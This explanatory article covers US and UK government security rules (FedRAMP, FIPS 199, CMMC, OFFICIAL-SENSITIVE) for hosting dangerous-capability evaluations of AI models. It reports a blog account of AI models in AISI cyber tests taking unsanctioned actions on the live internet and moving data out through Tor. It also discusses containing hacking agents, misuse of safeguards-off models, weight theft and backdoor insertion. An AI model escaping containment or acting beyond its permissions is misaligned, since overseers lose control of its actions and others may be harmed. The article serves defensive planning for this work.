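# Government security regimes for hosting dangerous-capability research on AI: FedRAMP, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and their equivalents

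## What has to be protected when a model is tested for dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether an advanced AI model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The people who run these evaluations handle material that governments want protected, so rules about government information determine which computers they may use. In the United States, the main scheme for unclassified data in the cloud is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks commercial cloud services against fixed lists of security measures. The United Kingdom relies more on judgement, and the department that owns a risk decides whether a system is secure enough. This includes systems for material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which is in the lowest British classification tier but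 needs tighter handling than the rest of that tier. Officials wrote both sets of rules for ordinary government business, years before any government had a team testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, not a pass/fail test. (The institute is now the AI Security Institute, or AISI.) *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as a check on whether a model can enable large-scale harm before safety measures are in place. Testing a model without those measures creates much of the security problem. A commercial chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals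 learns little about what the underlying model can do. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off model, a version whose developer has removed or disabled the filters.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards among the things the institute needs for good work. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers in May 2026. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST said that developers frequently supply such models and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

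### One test and what it leaves on the host

In a hypothetical test, a government team has three weeks with a model that its developer plans to release the following month. Half of the work is on biology. Specialists have written 200 open-ended questions, with expert answers and a marking scheme. A second AI model grades the replies against the scheme, and human experts check a sample of the grades. For the other half, on cyber capabilities, the team gives the model software tools and tests whether it can find a "flag" hidden on a target machine in a practice network. AISI has described using both methods. Three weeks would be generous, since AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

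All of this runs on a host, meaning the computers, the network and the staff who operate them. By the last day, the host holds the questions and expert answers, the transcripts of every exchange, the results, and either access to the model with its safeguards off or a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Someone planning a biological attack would want the test questions and, much more, the expert answers. A good question closely reflects a real obstacle in making a weapon, and the answer explains how to get past it. AISI has said that detailed modelling of a risk often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Ministers gave a similar reason in 2023 for their view that only governments can run national-security evaluations.

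The developer also has a less sinister interest in the questions. If they enter its next training run, later scores will partly measure familiarity. AISI therefore wants non-logging guarantees, under which a company keeps no record of the prompts that evaluators send. Tampering is harder to notice than theft and possibly worse for the test. If someone altered the marking scheme so that correct answers scored zero, the team would report in good faith that a dangerous model was harmless. The cyber tasks may need less secrecy. The public library that accompanies AISI's testing software offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and a practice puzzle built from well-known flaws is of little use to an attacker.

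How much of the model the host holds depends on the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read replies, so the host may hold only login credentials while the model stays on the developer's machines. A thief who obtains those credentials can use the model with its safeguards off until someone cancels the credentials. A dishonest team member can also misuse the model, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses an unfiltered version to help with a cyberattack.

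Stolen weights are a bigger loss, because nobody can revoke a copy. Foreign intelligence services and rival companies would want them for their commercial value, and criminals would want a model that never refuses. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA model, which was given to approved researchers in February 2023 and whose full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since an adversary could plant a hidden trigger or remove the safety training. Testers can also create hazards themselves. AISI warned that evaluators' work might lead to systems more dangerous than the ones they started with. Extra training on specialist material is the most obvious way this could happen.

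In the biology half, transcripts may be the most harmful thing on the disk. If the model answers a hard question correctly with its safeguards off, the transcript contains both the answer and the prompt that produced it. An attacker can use the answer immediately and try the prompt on the public version later. Competitors can use transcripts in bulk to train an imitation of the model, a practice called distillation. An intruder could also damage the evidence by altering transcripts, for example by deleting the one run in which something went badly wrong.

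The results are shorter and more politically sensitive. A hostile government would learn from them what the model can do, which weaknesses the testers found and, by implication, which threats the testing government worries about. Rivals and investors would want to know before launch if a model had alarmed its testers. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results among the less risky things to share overall, but give them the highest severity rating for accidental exposure. These ratings are informed judgements based on published research, reported incidents and consultation with 39 experts, not counts of thefts. The project, which Google supported, did not cover government testers. Results also need protection from forgery, because developers use them to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. A falsely low score could allow a release with weak safeguards.

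### Classification, certification, permission to operate and vetting

If the team asks its security officer whether it can put all this on a commercial cloud, the officer has to settle several separate questions that people outside the field tend to treat as one.

| Requirement | What it applies to | Who decides | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information | The government body responsible for the information | Are the expert answers unclassified, or secret? |
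| Certification | A service that many customers use | In the United States, FedRAMP, for cloud services and unclassified data | Does the cloud provider meet a recognized set of security rules? |
| Permission to operate | One system in one use | A US agency official, or the UK department that owns the risk | Will someone accept the risk of running this test on this setup? |
| Vetting | A person | Government vetting authorities | May this biologist see the answers? |

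The term "accreditation" adds to the confusion. It generally means an official finding that a system is secure enough for a stated kind of information, but people use it for both certification and permission to operate.

The answers in the table need not agree. FedRAMP certification covers only unclassified data, so it does not allow a provider to host a question set that an official has classified as secret. Before work starts, an agency official must also issue an authorization to operate (ATO), which is a decision to accept the risk of running a particular system. A team that uses machines in its own building has no cloud service to certify but still needs an ATO. American agencies also hold a large body of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires them to protect even though it is not classified.

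A government can also classify only part of a test. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that goes through this process is still a commercial product, but the measurement is classified. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the threshold above which the government takes a special interest is classified too. In the invented test, an official might class the expert answers as secret and leave the practice network unclassified. The team would then need two hosts, or one host built to the stricter standard for everything.

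A biologist who has seen a model's answers can remember and disclose them, a risk that assessments of computer systems do not cover. Staff are therefore vetted, a process Americans call security clearance. Vetted staff still do not have access to everything. AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a named list, and gives access only where people need it. The June 2026 order treats insider risk as a condition separate from cybersecurity when developers give the government access to an unreleased model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework that followed includes limits on employees' access to the models, storage in high-security environments and detailed logs.

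### Secrecy and containment

All of these requirements concern people who might take or alter something the host has. In the cyber half of the test, the model, which the host itself is running, may also do damage outside the test.

Secrecy here means that unauthorized people cannot read or change what the host holds, and containment means that the model cannot reach anything beyond the test. Most accreditation is aimed at secrecy. Its controls (required security measures, such as logging every access or encrypting stored data) are mainly designed to stop outsiders from getting in and employees from misusing accounts. Some controls, especially network restrictions, also help with containment. But disk encryption does not stop an agent that the team has logged in, given tools and told to break into things.

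In the invented test, the answers to the biology questions need a great deal of secrecy, but the model needs very little containment because it only answers in plain text. The cyber tasks need strong containment but little secrecy, at least where the puzzles are public. A host could therefore have every certificate required for the biology questions and still be poorly suited to running a capable hacking agent.

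According to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems through the anonymity network Tor on 28 July 2026, during cyber tests of two models. The post says AISI reported that its AI research system had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

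Written guidance on containment relies more on judgment than a list of controls does. The engineering playbook that AISI released in June 2026 has a separate layer for isolating tests, in which the strength of the containment depends on the risk of the work. According to AISI's description of its sandboxing tools (a sandbox is a closed-off environment for running untrusted programs), senior responsible owners and technical leads make that choice together, case by case. Hurel and colleagues also distinguish hostile exploitation and accidental compromise from misbehaviour that arises in the model, and they concentrate on the risks that people cause.

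Secrecy and containment can also conflict. A team wants a complete record of what a model did to see whether it tried to escape, but each record is another sensitive file to protect. The non-logging guarantee that stops the developer from seeing the testers' questions also makes it harder for the developer to notice if someone misuses the model while its safeguards are off. Disconnecting the host from the internet helps with both secrecy and containment, but it rules out the common arrangement in which the model stays with the developer and testers reach it over a network.

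### Who has to follow the rules

Government bodies must follow these security regimes, and so must contractors that handle government information or run systems on a government's behalf. The team in the example works inside government, so the requirement applies to it.

The regimes generally don't apply when a private evaluator runs the same test with its own money, using questions its own specialists wrote from unclassified sources. The evaluator doesn't need a FedRAMP-certified cloud, an ATO or government-vetted staff. Its obligations are to the developer, under a contract or a memorandum of understanding, as Hurel and colleagues describe. Charnock and colleagues list terms that a developer could borrow from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts that disable themselves, personnel screening and on-site rooms for reading documents. A nervous developer might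 ask for as much protection as a government would, but it would do so as a business partner.

The exemption depends on whose data and money are involved, so an evaluator can lose it without changing its methods. An evaluator that accepts a government contract or uses the government's biology questions should expect the government's handling rules to apply. Developers have more freedom. The June 2026 order lets them offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and a clause in the order rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence.

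Other laws can still apply to private parties, including export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. According to RUSI, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one on 12 June 2026 to direct Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic cut off every customer. A privately funded evaluator that relied on Anthropic for access to either model would have lost it that day, however secure its host.

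## United States, 2002 to 2024: control baselines and the authorization to operate

The American rules start with the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2002. It made the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and computer systems. Congress replaced the text in 2014 but kept that arrangement. The current section of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires protection in proportion to the harm a breach would cause and security testing at least once a year. The duty also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so the agency head is still responsible for security when a company is hired to host the agency's AI tests.

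In FISMA, Congress left most of the technical detail to NIST, which had to write a standard for sorting systems by potential harm and a set of minimum requirements for each category. CAISI therefore works under rules that its parent agency wrote. Separate rules cover classified information and "national security systems", which the U.S. Code (2008) defines to include systems for intelligence and cryptologic work.

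### From a category to a signature

An ordinary agency system goes through seven steps, which NIST (2016) lists as prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Preparation mostly means deciding who is responsible for what. The agency then categorizes the system by how much damage a breach could do, and the category determines which security controls the agency must select.

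The controls come from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, first published in 2005. Revision 5, from 2020, has more than 1,000 entries, counting both the basic controls and the "enhancements" that strengthen them. They cover encryption and limits on failed log-in attempts, but also fire protection, visitor records and what happens when an employee leaves. No system needs all of them. NIST selected three minimum sets, or baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact. An agency can tailor its baseline by adding controls, substituting equivalents or explaining why a control doesn't apply.

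Once the controls are in place, an assessor tests whether they work, and the results go to a senior official in an authorization package. Circular A-130, the government-wide information policy that the White House budget office OMB revised in 2016, sets the package's minimum contents: the security and privacy plans, the assessments of both kinds of control, and any plan for fixing remaining weaknesses. If satisfied, the official signs the ATO and so accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country. An older federal standard called this decision "accreditation", according to NIST's glossary.

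An official can authorize a system with known flaws if the work seems worth the remaining risk, and another official might refuse to authorize an identical system put to a different use. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. Older OMB policy called for a fresh authorization at least every three years. Under the 2016 circular, an agency that monitors a system continuously will typically reauthorize it only when the risk rises above what the agency had agreed to tolerate.

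### Rating the invented test

The categorization step follows Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). For each type of information on the system, the agency separately rates the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the information without permission), integrity (someone alters or destroys it without permission) and availability (authorized people can't get at it). Each rating is Low if the harm would be limited, Moderate if serious, and High if severe or catastrophic. Harm to people is rated High rather than Moderate if it involves loss of life or life-threatening injury.

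Suppose the government team from the earlier example is American, its hacking puzzles are public, and the model with its safeguards turned off stays on the developer's machines. The ratings below are illustrative and are not CAISI's.

| Information on the host | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Biology questions, expert answers and marking scheme | High | Moderate | Low |
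| Transcripts of the biology tests | High | Moderate | Low |
| Login credentials for the model | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Results | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Whole system** | **High** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The expert answers are rated High for confidentiality because someone who stole them might use them to kill people. FIPS 199 bases the rating on the size of the harm, which is the reply to a sceptical official who might argue that Moderate is enough because a set of answers is a long way from a working weapon. Agencies are supposed to consider threats and vulnerabilities alongside the category when they assess risk, so a low chance of theft doesn't by itself lower the rating. One of the standard's own examples seems a fair precedent. In it, a law enforcement body rates its most sensitive investigative files High for confidentiality and Moderate for integrity and availability.

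The Moderate rating for integrity is more arguable, because it assumes that the human experts who check a sample of grades would notice a corrupted marking scheme. An official who thought a false low score could lead to a dangerous model reaching the market might well choose High. Availability is easy to rate, since an outage would delay the team by a few days and hurt nobody.

For each kind of loss, the system as a whole takes the highest rating of anything on it, a rule known as the high water mark. In the notation of FIPS 199, the answer is:

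SC test system = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

SC stands for security category. A companion standard, FIPS 200, reduces the three ratings to one. If any rating is High, the system is high-impact, and its agency starts from the High baseline for the whole system.

FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) gives 323 controls for commercial services at Moderate and 410 at High, an increase of 87, or about 27%. Many of the added controls are unrelated to secrecy. NIST's High baseline, for instance, adds a long-term alternative power supply and recovery from failure within a fixed time. The team rated availability Low, but it starts with the High baseline, including its strong protection against power cuts, because the biology answers are dangerous.

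NIST lets an agency apply the lower baseline to a control that serves only availability or integrity, provided that the original ratings justify it and the change doesn't weaken confidentiality. Someone has to justify and document each change separately. A commercial cloud provider seeking a High certification has much less room to make such changes, because it sells one service to many agencies.

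The team could also split the system, putting the biology questions and their transcripts on one host and the hacking tests on another. According to OMB's circular, agencies have significant flexibility in deciding where one system ends and another begins. The host for the hacking tests would rate Moderate, Moderate and Low, making it a moderate-impact system and removing 87 controls from the starting list.

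That saving applies to the half of the test that needs the stronger containment. FIPS 199 rates only breaches of the information on the host, and an AI agent can escape without causing one. The official who signs the ATO can consider the risk of escape, because the signature covers risk to other organizations, but nothing in the three ratings would lead the official to do so.

### FedRAMP, from one agency to many

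NIST's process suits a system that an agency owns and can inspect, but it is awkward for commercial cloud services, where many agencies may rent from the same provider and none controls the machines. The Federal Chief Information Officer set up FedRAMP by memorandum on 8 December 2011 so that agencies could share one assessment of a cloud service.

On the usual route, a provider first found an agency that wanted its service and would sponsor it. The provider then wrote a system security plan, which described the service, its boundary and its data flows, and explained how it met every control in the chosen baseline. Next, the provider hired an independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP, which wrote a test plan, ran the tests and reported the results. The provider listed the remaining flaws, with dates for fixing them, in a "plan of action and milestones". The sponsor's official reviewed the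 package and signed a letter granting an authorization to operate (ATO). FedRAMP then did its own check and listed the service in a public marketplace for other agencies to use. The rules in FedRAMP (2026) still require the sponsor's signed letter on this route.

A provider could instead go to the Joint Authorization Board. Its members were the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which ran FedRAMP. The board gave only "provisional" authorizations, because it could not accept risk on another agency's behalf.

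The baselines are NIST's with some additions. FedRAMP published its Revision 5 versions on 30 May 2023, and its transition overview gives the counts.

| FedRAMP baseline, Revision 5 | Controls | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 156 | Up from 125; NIST's own 149 plus seven |
| Tailored, for low-risk software services | 156 | The assessor tests 66 and the provider vouches for 90 |
| Moderate | 323 | Slightly fewer than under Revision 4 |
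| High | 410 | Fewer than under Revision 4 |

These official counts are a poor measure of effort or security, because a written policy on staff training and the encryption of stored data each count as one control.

An agency that uses a FedRAMP-authorized service must still issue its own ATO, partly because FISMA makes the agency head responsible and FedRAMP has no power to change that. The provider can lock the data centre and patch its servers, but only the customer can decide which of its biologists may open the file of expert answers. FedRAMP also deliberately leaves some controls out of its baselines. According to FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released* (2023), agencies remain responsible for program management controls, which concern how an agency runs security as a whole. The transition overview also leaves most privacy controls to agencies, because those controls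 depend on the data involved.

### The 2022 law and the 2024 memorandum

FedRAMP operated for eleven years without its own statute, until Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the act established the program as a standard, reusable approach to cloud services that process unclassified information. The act also created a FedRAMP Board and required OMB to write new guidance.

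OMB's director issued the guidance on 25 July 2024 as memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). It cancelled the 2011 memorandum and set out new rules. The central one is the "presumption of adequacy", which comes from the act. If a service holds a FedRAMP authorization at a given impact level, an agency must presume that the security assessment behind it is adequate for an ATO at that level or below. An agency can depart from the presumption only if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the existing package "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then repeats the assessment work, it must record why.

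In the invented test, the team could rely on the presumption for a cloud service authorized at High. A Moderate service would be harder to use for the biology questions. Young allows an agency to tailor the controls and then authorize a service at a higher level than its FedRAMP authorization, but the agency would have to justify the difference itself.

The memorandum also let FedRAMP's director sign a "program authorization" for a service that had no agency sponsor but that several agencies were likely to want. Young asked FedRAMP to accept some outside security certificates in place of new assessments and to collect evidence as machine-readable data. Providers would generally be able to update an authorized service without asking permission for each change. They also should not have to build a separate version of their cloud for government customers, because Young thought agencies benefit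 from the security work that goes into the commercial product. GSA adopted much of this in FedRAMP 20x, a new assessment route it announced in March 2025.

### Defense impact levels

The Defense Department has its own scale for cloud services, which builds on FedRAMP. The department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide of 2015 set out the scale in its present form. An earlier version also had Levels 1 and 3, which the department merged with neighbouring levels.

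| Impact level | What it may hold | What the department adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | Little beyond FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | CUI | Defense-specific controls |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | Further controls, and physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | Dedicated facilities, a classified network and cleared staff |

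These impact levels are easy to confuse with the Low, Moderate and High ratings of FIPS 199, which describe how bad a breach would be. The defense levels describe which kinds of information a cloud may hold. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the defense levels don't bind its systems. They would matter if a military partner supplied test material and insisted on storing it in a defense-approved cloud.

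### Contractors that hold controlled information

A document can be designated controlled unclassified information (CUI) only on the basis of a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so an official can't designate it just because its contents are alarming. The National Archives runs the CUI program and keeps the register of categories. Its 2016 regulation makes Moderate the minimum confidentiality rating for CUI on a federal system.

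The rules for a contractor depend on what it is doing with the information. If a company runs a system on an agency's behalf, such as a test environment that CAISI has hired it to operate, that is legally a federal information system. It needs the NIST 800-53 controls and an ATO, like a system in a government building. If the company merely receives CUI in the course of a contract and keeps it on its own office network, a shorter list applies, NIST Special Publication 800-171. Revision 2 of that list has 110 requirements, which NIST derived from the Moderate baseline by keeping what protects confidentiality and dropping most of the rest. (NIST issued a Revision 3 in May 2024, but the Defense Department kept its contractors on Revision 2.)

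The Defense Department has required contractors to follow 800-171 through a standard contract clause, with a deadline of the end of 2017 for full compliance. For years it relied largely on contractors to report their own compliance, and it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify those reports. The final CMMC program rule was published in October 2024 and took effect that December, and the department began adding CMMC requirements to contracts in November 2025.

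CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information that is not CUI, and requires 15 simple safeguards and a yearly self-assessment. Level 2 covers CUI, and contractors must meet all 110 requirements. Some may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against capable, persistent attackers, and government assessors check compliance.

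A defense contractor that puts CUI in a commercial cloud must use a service that meets FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent. Under a December 2023 Defense Department memorandum, a service is equivalent only if a FedRAMP-recognized assessor finds that it meets every control in the Moderate baseline. This is arguably harder than getting FedRAMP authorization, which a provider can receive with flaws still to fix. The requirement applies whenever the cloud stores, processes or transmits CUI, so a contractor can't avoid it by deleting the files after each session.

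CMMC is a defense program. A private evaluator working for NIST or another civilian agency had to check its contract to see which CUI rules applied, because no single clause covered all civilian contracts in this period. The government proposed one in January 2025.

### What a NIST evaluator needs before its first test

In the invented test, the material that most clearly fits the definition of CUI belongs to the developer. Federal law protects trade secrets that companies give to agencies, and the CUI register has a category for proprietary business information. The login credentials, unpublished details of the model and many of the results would probably qualify, as would the weights if the developer handed them over. Results that expose weaknesses in a government system could fall into a separate category for such vulnerabilities. The public hacking puzzles would not be CUI.

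The biology questions are harder to place. The register has a category for certain unclassified nuclear information, which could cover parts of a test on nuclear topics. It has no equally obvious category for biological knowledge that is merely dangerous, although export-control rules cover some technical details. The expert answers may therefore not be CUI. They would still need protection, and the High rating stands, because FIPS 199 applies to all unclassified federal information, whether or not it is CUI.

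The team needs an ATO for the test system before it runs anything. Control CA-6 in the NIST catalogue, reproduced in *CA-6 Authorization*, requires the responsible official to authorize a system before it begins operating. The official must also accept any controls the system inherits, such as the locks and guards at a cloud provider's data centre. A team with three weeks of access to a model therefore needs a standing environment that an official has already approved, because starting the seven steps on the day the developer sends the credentials would use up that time.

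The test system does not normally need its own FedRAMP authorization, because Young's memorandum excludes systems that run on cloud infrastructure and serve only one agency's operations. The underlying commercial cloud does need one, because it processes federal information for the agency. The agency must also have authorized its own use of that cloud.

The remaining option is to keep the model on the developer's machines. The team would then have to send the biology questions there, and those questions are federal information because government staff wrote them. FedRAMP covers cloud services that process federal information "on behalf of" an agency. On a literal reading, the developer's service might need a FedRAMP authorization before it received the first question, which would be absurd for a safeguards-off model that will exist for a few weeks. On another reading, the developer isn't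 processing anything on the agency's behalf, because it is only letting the agency inspect its own product. The memorandum's list of exclusions does not mention this situation.

Under the memorandum, FedRAMP must create temporary authorizations of up to twelve months for trials of new services, which might suit a short test. The team could also ask for the weights and run the model inside its own authorized system. That would keep the questions inside that system, but the host would then hold the weights, which might warrant a High rating of their own.

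### Documents, repeated reviews and the case for sharing

The most common complaint about this process is that it rewards good documents more than good security, and that agencies repeatedly review the same service. Officials have said much the same. OMB's notice of its revised circular in the Federal Register (2016) described a shift away from treating security and privacy requirements as "compliance exercises". In 2024 Young was still warning that "unthinking adherence" to agency habits could make a commercial cloud service less secure. She wanted FedRAMP to have enough experts to challenge providers' claims and, in some cases, to run mock attacks on their systems.

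FedRAMP was meant to end the repeated reviews. Federal News Network's *OMB’s new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points* traces the presumption of adequacy to the program's original goal, "authorize once and use many". Congress wrote that presumption into law, which suggests that agencies had not already been accepting each other's assessments, but this doesn't show how often they repeated the work.

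Some of the paperwork is necessary. Reviewers need to know where the data go to judge whether the controls protect them, but FedRAMP's staff reported in 2023 that providers were still submitting inadequate diagrams of their boundaries and data flows, and incomplete accounts of where they used encryption. For an AI test, a new document that accurately described the data's route would be more useful than several hundred pages about password policy. Its diagram would have to show, among other things, that the transcripts of the biology questions don't end up in a logging service that the cloud provider rents from another company.

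The argument for shared baselines is that without them every agency would have to start with all 323 controls of a Moderate service, or all 410 of a High one, on machines it doesn't own. Young reports that agencies had reused existing authorizations "hundreds of times across over 300 offerings" since 2011. This vague government count shows that reuse happened, but not how much work each reuse saved or how many of those agencies reviewed the whole package again. Over 300 services in thirteen years also looks small beside the "many thousands" that Young wanted agencies to be able to use.

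The testing team would get most of the benefit from the layers that every customer shares, such as buildings, power, servers and the basic network. With a suitable authorized cloud, the team can inherit much of the control over these layers and spend its time on matters specific to the test that no FedRAMP assessor will have reviewed, such as who may read the expert answers and which addresses the hacking agent can reach.

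## United Kingdom, 2014 to 2024: OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and risk decisions by departments

The United Kingdom also began by checking cloud services centrally, but stopped in 2014. That year it replaced its system for classifying information. A British testing team still works under the arrangement those two changes produced.

Until April 2014, officials sorted information into six categories: Unclassified, Protect, Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to *Security classifications in the cloud environment* (2014) from the Digital Marketplace, the government's online shop for technology services. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* (2013), which took effect on 2 April 2014, cut these to three: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Richards (2014), in *Security accreditation*, told cloud buyers that OFFICIAL now covered anything up to Restricted, along with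 some material that officials had over-marked as Confidential.

Richards was head of security for G-Cloud, the catalogue through which public bodies buy cloud services, and his post also announced the end of numbered "impact levels". These ran from one to six, according to the trade site Tech Monitor. Officials had designed them as a common way to record the result of an impact assessment, one step in judging a system's risks. Buyers and suppliers came to use them as product labels, calling a cloud service "IL2" or "IL3". Richards wrote that the levels had been "widely misused" and that nobody should use them as a label for accreditation or as shorthand in a contract.

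Until the summer of 2014, G-Cloud services went through Pan Government Accreditation, in which a team at CESG, the technical authority that later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examined each service on behalf of all public bodies. Pinsent Masons' *G-Cloud security process*, a law firm's history of the scheme, reports that no supplier had completed the process five months after the first G-Cloud catalogue went live. A company that ran its software on someone else's cloud could not rely on the host's certificates alone, and often the host had to be accredited too. In the Digital Marketplace's *Tell us your views* (2014), the government called it "unsustainable" to put a growing number of services through central accreditation. According to the Digital Marketplace's *Security update from G-Cloud* (2014), G-Cloud stopped taking applications for accreditation on 30 July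 2014, except for services connected to the Public Services Network, a shared government network.

Suppliers now described their own security by choosing from prepared answers for each service and naming the evidence behind each one. The Digital Marketplace's *The G-Cloud security approach* (2014) ranked the answers in three grades: unsupported assertions, assertions checked by an independent party, and assertions backed by a government body's own accreditation. Suppliers who commented on the draft counted 56 questions per service and found some of them useless. One question was whether a data centre had "suitable" physical security, and a commenter observed that a company with a locked server room would answer yes, as would one with biometric doors and guard dogs. The government promised random audits. The Digital Marketplace's *The G-Cloud 6 security questions* (2014) adds that buyers could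 report exaggerated claims and that a supplier who failed to correct them could be removed from the catalogue.

### What OFFICIAL covers and what -SENSITIVE adds

The Cabinet Office issued a new version of the classification policy on 30 June 2023 and amended it on 5 August 2024. In March 2026 the UK government's *Government Security Classifications* (2013), the web page that collects the policy documents, still listed August 2024 as the last update.

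The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) assigns most of what the public sector produces to the OFFICIAL tier. According to the policy, a leak of this material should cause no more than moderate damage, but in exceptional cases a leak of the more sensitive material could threaten someone's life. The Cabinet Office's 2013 list of likely attackers ran from pressure groups and investigative journalists to competent hackers and most criminals. The current list adds disloyal or careless staff and "state actors". The government offers "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection", having decided not to pay for controls that would reliably stop the most capable attackers. A department that stores model weights at OFFICIAL therefore accepts that a determined foreign intelligence service might get them.

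The American team in the earlier example rated its biology answers High because of the size of the possible harm. A British official also has to consider who is likely to want the answers and how capable those people are. SECRET is for information whose compromise would probably threaten life directly and which needs defending against highly capable attackers. An official could reasonably classify the expert answers as either OFFICIAL or SECRET. If they are SECRET, they need separate computers and vetted staff. The rest of this section assumes the official kept them at OFFICIAL.

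They would then almost certainly carry the -SENSITIVE marking. It applies to OFFICIAL information that is not for publication, is of at least some interest to attackers, activists or the media, and is likely to cause moderate damage if compromised. The 2013 policy defined the category more loosely, as a "limited subset" that could do more damage if lost, stolen or published, and called for the marking where there was a clear need to restrict who saw the information. The government tightened the definition in 2023 to reduce confusion and make departments more consistent, according to its *Guidance 1.7* (2024), a set of frequently asked questions.

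The UK government's *Guidance 1.1* (2024) sets out the handling that the marking brings, and nearly all of it concerns what people do.

| Situation | OFFICIAL | OFFICIAL marked -SENSITIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about it while working remotely | Shared spaces are acceptable, with care about smart listening devices | Only in a private space |
| Paper in the office | In an opaque folder or container when not in use | The same, and under lock and key when unattended |
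| Files | In shared areas of the department's systems | Only in folders where everyone with access needs to know |
| Passing it to another organization | Where there is a need to know, without asking the creator | Where there is a strict need to know, and local policy may require the creator's permission |
| Posting paper abroad | One cover and a trackable courier | Two opaque covers, a trackable courier and the creator's permission |

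The person who creates the information can add a handling instruction. If the expert answers were marked RECIPIENTS ONLY, for example, a team member could not pass them on without the creator's approval. The label COMMERCIAL would suit the developer's unpublished details. The Cabinet Office notes that handling instructions add no technical protection. The -SENSITIVE marking does not require national security vetting, because everyone working at OFFICIAL needs only the government's standard pre-employment check. This is light protection for a file that could help someone kill people. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2024) asks organizations to identify OFFICIAL information that could threaten life if it leaked, and to consider measures above their usual baseline.

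### Claims of "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE accreditation"

No scheme accredits cloud services as OFFICIAL or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Classifications describe information, and the 2013 policy expressly excluded the computer systems that store or process it. SENSITIVE is only a marking within the OFFICIAL tier. Suppliers still advertise the accreditation, but an undated Tech Monitor article says the claim means "nothing whatsoever" and quotes Cabinet Office guidance that tells buyers not to look for assurance that a system is "good for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE". Under the current controls table in Guidance 1.5, computer services "must be accredited" only at SECRET and TOP SECRET.

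Tech Monitor blames a seller's market, in which public bodies had been told to consider the cloud first and many suppliers wanted their business. The government's own wording probably contributed. Richards ended his 2014 post by promising to explain how suppliers would get "an OFFICIAL status". According to two replies beneath it, existing accreditations at levels 2 and 3 would be suitable for OFFICIAL, and the central team would go on accrediting services "to OFFICIAL" until the next catalogue opened. So for a few months, some suppliers could truthfully have made a version of the claim. That July the government was still writing about "OFFICIAL cloud services", until a reader objected and an official explained that the phrase was shorthand for services appropriate for OFFICIAL information.

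A buyer who hears the claim today can still ask what evidence supports it. The supplier may have a good independent certificate, or another department may have approved the same service for similar data. Either would be useful, but the buyer's department still has to make its own risk decision.

### How a department decides

If the invented testing team were British and wanted to put its questions, transcripts and results on a commercial cloud, someone in its department would have to take responsibility for the risk. Guidance 1.5 suggests that the chief executive, the permanent secretary (a ministry's most senior civil servant) or a risk board should set how much risk the organization will tolerate. Security chiefs and the officials responsible for particular sets of information advise on the controls. Each organization assigns these roles itself, so the team may first have to find out who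 decides. An American team would know from the start that it needed one named official's signature on an ATO.

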